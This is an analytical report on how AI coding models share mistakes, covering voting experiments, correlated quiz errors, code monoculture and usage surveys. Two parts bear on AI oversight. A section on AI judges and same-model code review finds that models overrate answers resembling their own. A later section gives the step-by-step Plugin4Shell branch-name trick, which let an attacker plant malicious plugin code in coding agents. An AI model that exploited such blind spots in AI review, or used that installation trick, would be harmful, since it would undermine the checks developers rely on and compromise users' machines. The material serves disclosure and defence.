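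The average Z score rose to 3.39 on the edge cases. The researchers conclude that programs fail more alike on difficult inputs, but part of the rise comes from the larger number of tests. Z can't exceed √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so its limit is 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21. The two averages are roughly 68% and 76% of those limits, a much smaller difference.

Someone who wants to predict repeated flaws needs to know whether the models made the same mistake or merely struggled with the same hard input. This distinction doesn't matter to a company that runs two programs as a safeguard, because it only needs to know how often both fail.

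### What a vote gains

To put the overlap in practical terms, Nogueira and colleagues had groups of three or five programs vote on each test. They measured reliability as the chance that the majority passed every test for a problem. They also calculated how much each group would have gained if its members had failed independently, and what share of that gain it achieved:

| Programs voting | Reliability | Share of possible gain | Share when one model wrote them all |
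|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Voting among five programs raised reliability by 0.03, from a starting figure of 0.88. This was 44% of the possible gain, so programs that failed independently would have gained about 0.07 and reached roughly 0.95. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain. The starting figure looks high given that only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests were fully correct. Averaging by problem instead of by program may explain some of the difference.

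Choosing models carefully helps. Voting among five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least similar pair, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. Its best pairing, with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

The coding agents in the anti-missile experiment gained more from voting. Groups of three failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Voting removed the rare, severe failures, such as those of one program that was wrong on 10,469 inputs. But 18 programs shared the same geometry mistake, and any group with at least two of them still failed on 419 inputs.

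### How well this matches current practice

The twelve models are now old, and several were small even for their time. They also wrote each program in a single attempt. Current coding agents run their code, read the error messages and try again, which should remove many of the simpler shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues tested agents and still found a large overlap, but they used only one task.

Contest problems have exact instructions and one correct answer for every input. Nogueira and colleagues argue that models' mistakes should therefore overlap less on contest problems than on real projects, where several models could misread a vague requirement in the same way. The opposite is also possible, since many models have probably seen the standard solutions to popular contest problems, while code in a real project has to fit surroundings that differ from project to project. The results are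 good evidence that different models don't fail independently, but the exact figures may not apply to everyday software.

### The same type of flaw, the same failing input, the same code

Two programs can be alike in three ways that are easy to confuse:

| What the programs share | How researchers detect it | What it means for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| a type of flaw | sorting flaws into categories | knows what to look for, but may need a different attack for each program |
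| failure on the same input | running both on the same tests | one input makes both go wrong, perhaps for different reasons |
| identical exploitable code | comparing the code itself | one attack is likely to work on both, if outsiders can reach the code |

Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four of the students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. This is true in exact mathematics, but computers round numbers, so the two comparisons gave different results in some borderline cases. The mistake made each of the four programs fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

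Two programs can also fail the same test because of different faults. One may be too slow to handle a very large input, while the other runs out of memory on it, so they need different repairs.

Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that counting failed tests can hide a common cause. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. In another problem, many programs used a slow method and timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

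Much of the evidence on security is about types of flaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models differed little and made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes such patterns to the human-written public code that models learned from. If this is right, AI code should contain many of the weaknesses already common in human code, whichever company made the model.

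The anti-missile task allows a small direct comparison between people and AI. According to Ron and colleagues, a later analysis of the students' programs traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry. The agents' joint failures also came mainly from geometry. People and models seem to find some of the same things difficult, although this doesn't show that they wrote the same faulty code.

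Programs from the same AI model are often similar. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs' text and structure on a scale where 1 means identical. In C++, two programs from the same model scored 0.76 on average, and two from different models scored 0.55. Because these scores describe whole programs, a pair with a high score can still differ in the one line an attacker could exploit, so evidence of identical flaws has to come from real projects.

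### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Researchers have measured shared errors on a much larger scale with multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of results. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

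Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for these links.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend by a different method. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers removed the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

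**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, unrelated models would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. A pair that agrees on 91% has a similarity of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

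Goel and colleagues applied the full measure to 130 models and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more accurate models were more alike in their mistakes.

These results seem to contradict those of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. One reason may be that the quiz studies measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer, while the coding study measured whether two programs failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. Stronger models also avoided the simple errors that weaker ones shared, such as the slow method that timed out. Both findings could be true if better models share fewer easy mistakes but more of the difficult ones that remain.

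Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the trend. Question writers include tempting wrong options, so two unrelated test takers would agree more often than two random guessers. And if the official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and appear to share a mistake. The increase in similarity may still be real, but the same trend may not hold for code.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models are likely to fail together from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together. Compression shortens repeated patterns, so answers with a similar structure shrink more. They then repeated the measurement with the characters shuffled so they could remove the effects of length and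 letter frequency.

On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers. The link was weak. After allowing for ability and how similar the answers were in meaning, the average correlation was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank.

It was still strong enough to help in choosing a group. When Tieman and Markou selected five-model groups this way, the majority answer was wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other groups of similar ability. None of the test sets involved writing code.

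### When one model reviews another's code

Many teams now use an AI model to write code and the same model or another one to review it. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the writer, it will miss the writer's mistakes more often than it misses mistakes in general.

Ghanem expresses this as a formula. For each task, let b be the chance that the writer introduces a certain kind of flaw, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. Then

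**share of tasks where a flaw gets through = average b × average t + covariance of b and t**

The covariance is positive when the tasks on which the writer tends to go wrong are also those on which the reviewer tends to miss the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard:

| | Writer introduces a flaw | Reviewer misses it | Flaw gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
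| easy tasks | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| hard tasks | 18% | 50% | 9.0% |
| average | 10% | 30% | 4.6% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 3%, but flaws get through on 4.6% of tasks. The extra 1.6 percentage points are the covariance. A team that found its reviewer missed 30% of a standard set of flaws would therefore underestimate how many get through in its own code.

The formula also applies to human reviewers, since some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that using the same or similar models to write and review code makes the problem worse, because a model that treats a faulty pattern as normal is likely both to write it and to approve it. Ghanem offers no new measurements to support this hypothesis. A team could test it by comparing how often the reviewing model misses flaws in the writing model's code with how often it misses flaws from other sources.

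Experiments with AI judges support the idea. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark other models' answers, treating the judge's own answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they had also given. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

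These judges marked quiz answers, which is a different task from reviewing code. A reviewer can often recognize a mistake that it might have made itself, especially if it can run the program. A review by a model that shares the coding model's weaknesses is therefore less effective but still useful.

When the same model writes a program and its tests, the tests may repeat the program's mistakes. For example, a model might write a program that treats the circle through three points as always the smallest one around them. If the tests contain the same error, the faulty program will pass.

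Ghanem recommends using different models for writing and reviewing, and adding tools that don't rely on a language model. A static analysis tool's rules don't come from the models' training data, so it can catch flaws that both models miss. But it finds only the kinds of flaw its makers anticipated, and few such tools would have a rule about circles. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, mainly finds crashes, but the faulty programs returned a wrong answer without crashing.

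Another check is to have a second agent write the program again and compare the outputs. In the anti-missile experiment, this would often have exposed the circle mistake. But if a team had started with one of the 18 programs that shared the mistake and picked a second at random from the other 47, the second would have had a 36% chance of containing it too. Both programs would then have given the same wrong answer on the 419 inputs that the mistake affected.

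## Can heavy use of a few assistants make many projects fail together?

Most programmers now rely on a handful of assistants, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so one kind of mistake could appear in many unrelated projects at about the same time. Security researchers call heavy reliance on one product a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if everyone grows the same variety.

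### The warning about Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that nearly all personal computers had the same vulnerabilities because they ran Windows, which had about 94% of the US consumer market. An attack that worked on one machine would work on the next, so worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread very fast. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against these attacks, because the spares have the same flaw. The researchers proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

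Geer lost his job at a security consulting firm after the paper came out. Three years later he felt vindicated, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), because Microsoft had announced that Windows Vista would resist worms by putting parts of a program at random places in memory. An attack that depends on their exact location may then work on one copy of Windows and fail on another.

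Part of this argument applies to code from AI assistants. If many projects contain the same flaw, an attacker who learns to exploit it has many targets, and a backup program written by the same model may fail along with the original. But every Windows machine ran the same code, while an assistant writes new code for each project, so the same mistake can take different forms. A repeated flaw also doesn't spread between projects as a worm does.

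But the variation in AI code protects much less than Vista's scrambling does. Two programs can use different names and layouts and still contain the same mistake, as 18 of the anti-missile programs did.

### When a more accurate tool makes a group worse off

Geer and colleagues worried about rare disasters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also do harm under normal conditions.

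In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgment or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's next choice. If they rank the applicants separately, the second firm may spot a good applicant whom the first overlooked.

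Suppose that three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. A firm's own judgment puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With a standard model of ranking errors, the average value of the person a firm hires works out as follows:

| | Other firm uses its own judgment | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| firm uses its own judgment | 6.21 | 6.14 |
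| firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 6.18, although they would have got 6.21 if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

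The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on such losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The hiring result doesn't carry over directly to code, because it depends on firms competing for the same applicants. Two projects can use the same correct code without either losing anything. If everyone switches to the assistant that makes the fewest mistakes, the average number of flawed projects should fall. As in hiring, though, each team has a good reason to choose the most accurate assistant and little reason to care that its choice makes its failures more like everyone else's.

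### How concentrated is the use of assistants?

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the share who used each tool at work:

| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | – | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
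| JetBrains' own AI tools | – | 9% |
| OpenCode | – | 7% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

Many developers use more than one tool, so the shares overlap. Claude Code was the main tool for 31% of developers. JetBrains doesn't give that figure for the other tools, but it can't be higher than the share of developers who use each one. Those limits imply that two developers picked at random have the same main tool about 10% to 20% of the time.

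The share of developers who use a tool also differs from the share of code it writes. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that developers in the same survey said agents had written about 47% of their code in the previous month. The average was 58% among developers who mainly use Cursor, and JetBrains describes Claude Code's users as similar. If Claude Code wrote 58% of the code of the 31% of developers who mainly use it, it would account for about 18% of developers' new code, assuming all developers write equal amounts. This rough estimate is far below the share that Windows had, and it covers only new code, which is added to a large stock of older code.

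The tools' ranking depends on who takes the survey. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 people in late April, Copilot led Claude Code by 65% to 50% among those who work with a single agent.

Figures on the models behind the tools are scarcer. Copilot and Cursor let users choose among several companies' models, so people using different tools may get code from the same model. In mid-2025, 81% of developers used OpenAI's models and 45% of professionals used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The balance had shifted by early 2026, when engineers in a survey described in The Pixel Pioneers' *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) named two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, more often than all other models combined.

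By that measure, models were more concentrated than tools. But the survey counted mentions rather than code, and newer models have since replaced both of those models. This rapid turnover limits the damage from a mistake that only one version makes, because the mistake stops entering new code once people switch to the next version.

### What correlation does to a thousand projects

The danger from shared mistakes lies in how unevenly they occur. Suppose that each of n projects has a chance p of containing a certain flaw. The correlation between any two projects, ρ, is 0 if a flaw in one makes it no more likely in the other, and 1 if either all the projects have the flaw or none do. The share of projects affected is p on average, and its variance is

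**variance = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n**

The 1 in the square brackets comes from each project's own uncertainty, and (n − 1)ρ comes from its correlation with each of the others. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the result typically falls from the average.

With 1,000 projects and a 2% chance of the flaw, the expected number of flawed projects is 20 whatever the correlation. The standard deviation varies enormously:

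| Correlation (ρ) | Expected flawed projects | Standard deviation | Chance that a project has the flaw if another one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 15 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 | 12% |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 100% |

For ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × (1 + 999 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.00198. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.044, or 44 projects in 1,000. The last column shows that a seemingly small correlation links projects strongly when the flaw is rare.

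If projects tend to fail together, adding more of them doesn't average the risk away. With a million projects and no correlation, the standard deviation of the affected share would be about 0.014 percentage points. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, it would still be 4.4 points. Similarly, spare computers offer little protection against a Windows flaw if they all run Windows.

Errors can be correlated across projects simply because nobody knows in advance which mistakes a new model will make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model version in six makes a certain mistake in 12% of projects and the other five never make it, so the average rate is 2%. If 1,000 projects all use the same version, either about 120 have the flaw or none do. The correlation between any two projects is then about 0.1, and the number of flawed projects has a standard deviation of about 45.

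If the projects were instead spread evenly over six versions with unrelated faults, the standard deviation would fall to 19. Two projects chosen at random would then have a 17% chance of using the same version, which is within the 10% to 20% range for developers' main tools today. But different models share some of their mistakes, so in this example the current mix of tools would give a standard deviation between 19 and 45.

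Nobody has measured ρ for real projects. Researchers can't calculate it from the laboratory scores, because every program in those tests was written to solve the same problem, while the developers of most real projects never ask for the code in which a particular flaw could occur. To measure it, researchers would need many unrelated projects with the same kind of task and a record of which model wrote each one. They would also need to cover many model versions, because a single version gives only one result, such as 120 flawed projects, which can't show how much the number varies.

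A high correlation is probably harmful, because 120 flawed projects at once would do more damage than 20 on each of six occasions. An attacker could reuse one method on all 120, and the people who can repair such flaws would have to fix them all at the same time. But if half the projects moved to another assistant to reduce the correlation, and that assistant made the mistake twice as often, the expected number of flawed projects would rise from 20 to 30. A rule like the 50% limit for operating systems could increase the total number of flaws if the alternatives are worse. Claude Code, with 39% of developers, would already satisfy the limit.

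### Evidence from real projects

One large study seems to have found the same AI-made flaws in unrelated projects. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined changes to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories from 2022 to mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. Its abstract reports that "near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects" and suggests that shared models spread them.

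Wang and colleagues don't test this claim in the rest of the paper. They sorted vulnerabilities into types and measured the share of each type that their detector attributed to AI. The shares were highest for one type of mistake in escaping output (50.7%) and one in cryptography (43.1%). These results could show that AI tools favor certain types of flaw, but not that the flawed code is the same across projects, because they didn't compare code between projects.

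Even the evidence on types depends on the detector, which estimates from the code alone whether an AI wrote it. Wang and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of human and AI files. The human files dated from 2008 to 2010, before AI coding tools existed, and eleven AI models wrote the others. The detector found 72.2% of the AI files (its recall), and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written (its precision).

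We can calculate from those two figures how often it mistook human code for AI code. Given 1,000 AI files and 1,000 human ones, it would flag 722 of the AI files. If these are 71.6% of everything it flags, the total is about 1,008, so the other 286 are human. That means it flagged about 29% of human files.

This matters a great deal for the study's main estimate, that AI wrote between 25% and 45% of the files, depending on the language. If a is the true share of AI files, the detector should flag

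**flagged share = 0.722a + 0.286(1 − a)**

A project with no AI code at all would get a score of 29%. Solving for a gives a corrected share for each language:

| Language | Files flagged as AI-written | True share, if the test's error rates apply |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| C# | 45.4% | 38% |
| JavaScript, PHP and HTML | about 33% | about 10% |
| C | 27.3% | below zero |
| Java | 25.4% | below zero |

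A share can't be negative, so the detector must make fewer false alarms on modern C and Java files than it did in the test. Its error rate varies with the kind of file, since it flagged only 9.65% of configuration and data files. The corrected shares are therefore no more reliable than the originals. The calculation shows only that code could score 25% to 45% whether people wrote almost all of it or AI wrote a large part.

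The results over time also suggest many false alarms. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. Some programmers already had Copilot, but it is unlikely to have written most of the code in GitHub's leading projects.

The detector attributed fewer than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI. At the error rate in the test, it would have attributed a larger share to AI even if people had written every one. The paper also contradicts itself on whether AI helped or harmed security. It reports that AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixed in every language, but also that AI fixed a larger share than it introduced throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

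A more convincing study would start from flaws that researchers have already traced to AI tools, such as those listed by the Vibe Security Radar, and search other projects for similar code. It would also need to run the same search on older code written by people, to find out how often the pattern occurs without AI.

### One fault in four coding agents

The evidence is better for a shared fault in the assistants themselves. On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR reported a vulnerability in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how someone who controlled a plugin, an add-on for a coding agent, could replace the plugin's code with malicious code without the user doing anything.

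Online marketplaces for plugins try to prevent this by pinning each plugin to the hash, a string of 40 characters, of a commit that somebody has reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a news article with the same title, explains how the attack gets around the pin:

1. The attacker takes a plugin that a marketplace has already reviewed and pinned, and creates a new branch in its repository. Git allows almost any branch name, so the attacker names the branch after the pinned hash.
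2. The attacker puts malicious code on this branch and makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent asks Git for the pinned hash. Because the name now fits both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

Pinning to a hash works only if the program that fetches the code checks that the code matches the hash. The agents never did this, and a one-line check fixes the problem.

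AIR calls the fault a single design error that every major AI company made, but the Gemini version worked somewhat differently. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a default branch named FETCH_HEAD could replace it in the next step. An attacker would have needed one method for Gemini and another for the other three agents.

Using several companies' agents would have given little protection against Plugin4Shell. Nobody has shown that an AI model wrote the faulty code in any of those agents. The flaw may well have arisen because engineers at four companies made the same assumption about Git, much as the students in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes in geometry.

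*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that AIR built working attacks in May and told the companies in June. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by the time of the announcement. Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot, and Google chose to retire Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so before the fix, an update could have turned a harmless plugin that was already installed into a malicious one.

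AIR estimates that the flaw affected millions of agents. The company sells protection for agent add-ons and so benefits from a high estimate, but the survey figures for Claude Code and Copilot make the estimate plausible. An attacker could have reached far fewer agents, because the attack works only on people who have installed a plugin that the attacker controls. AIR notes that a marketplace can block the branch-name method by accepting plugins only from hosts that refuse such names, as GitHub does.

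Plugin4Shell puts developers' computers at risk, not the code in their projects. But an agent normally has the same access as the person using it. If that person maintains a popular package, an attacker could use the agent to publish a malicious release, which would spread to the package's dependents like any other release.

### Copying before AI

Unrelated projects shared flaws before coding assistants existed. Fischer and colleagues showed in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) that programmers had copied insecure answers from Stack Overflow into Android apps. A fair measure of the harm from AI would therefore be how much it has increased the correlation in flaws across projects, which nobody has measured.

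Errors in Stack Overflow answers may be easier to catch than errors from an AI assistant, but they may also spread for longer. A Stack Overflow answer is public, so an expert can post a warning under it, and researchers can search other software for the same text. An assistant answers privately and words its answer differently each time. But a bad Stack Overflow answer can stay online for many years, while most programmers switch to a new model within months.

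A company can also correct a model for everyone at once. If Anthropic or OpenAI learns that its model often writes a certain flaw, it can train the next version to avoid it, or add an instruction to the assistant, which takes effect sooner. No one could have corrected the habits of millions of separate programmers so quickly. A monoculture therefore makes flaws in future code easier to prevent, but an update that causes a new kind of flaw would also affect many projects at once.

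Updating a model doesn't repair the code it has already written. In the earlier example, assistants produced 1,000 flawed email scripts a month, so there would be 12,000 after a year, and even a perfect update would only prevent new ones. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the AI-made issues they tracked were still present. At that rate, about 2,700 of the flawed scripts would remain. Geer and colleagues made a similar point about Windows, where Slammer struck six months after Microsoft had released the patch. Those users at least had a patch to install, while nobody sends one to the owner of a script that an assistant wrote last year.

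A known pattern is also easy to search for. Wang and colleagues argue that models repeat a narrow set of insecure coding patterns, an "error signature" that checking tools and programming languages could guard against. Their evidence is weak because of the detector, but the general idea is sound. Once someone has described a flaw precisely, a static analysis rule can search thousands of projects for it within hours, whoever wrote them. This works best when the copies are nearly identical, which is also when one attack is likely to work on all of them.

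Attackers can run the same search. They can read every public repository and test websites for the flaw without seeing the code. They need only one unrepaired project, while defenders have to get every copy repaired. Defenders have some advantages, since a company can scan its private code, which outsiders can't read, and an assistant can check for known patterns whenever it edits a file. Neither helps with a project that its owner has stopped maintaining but left online.
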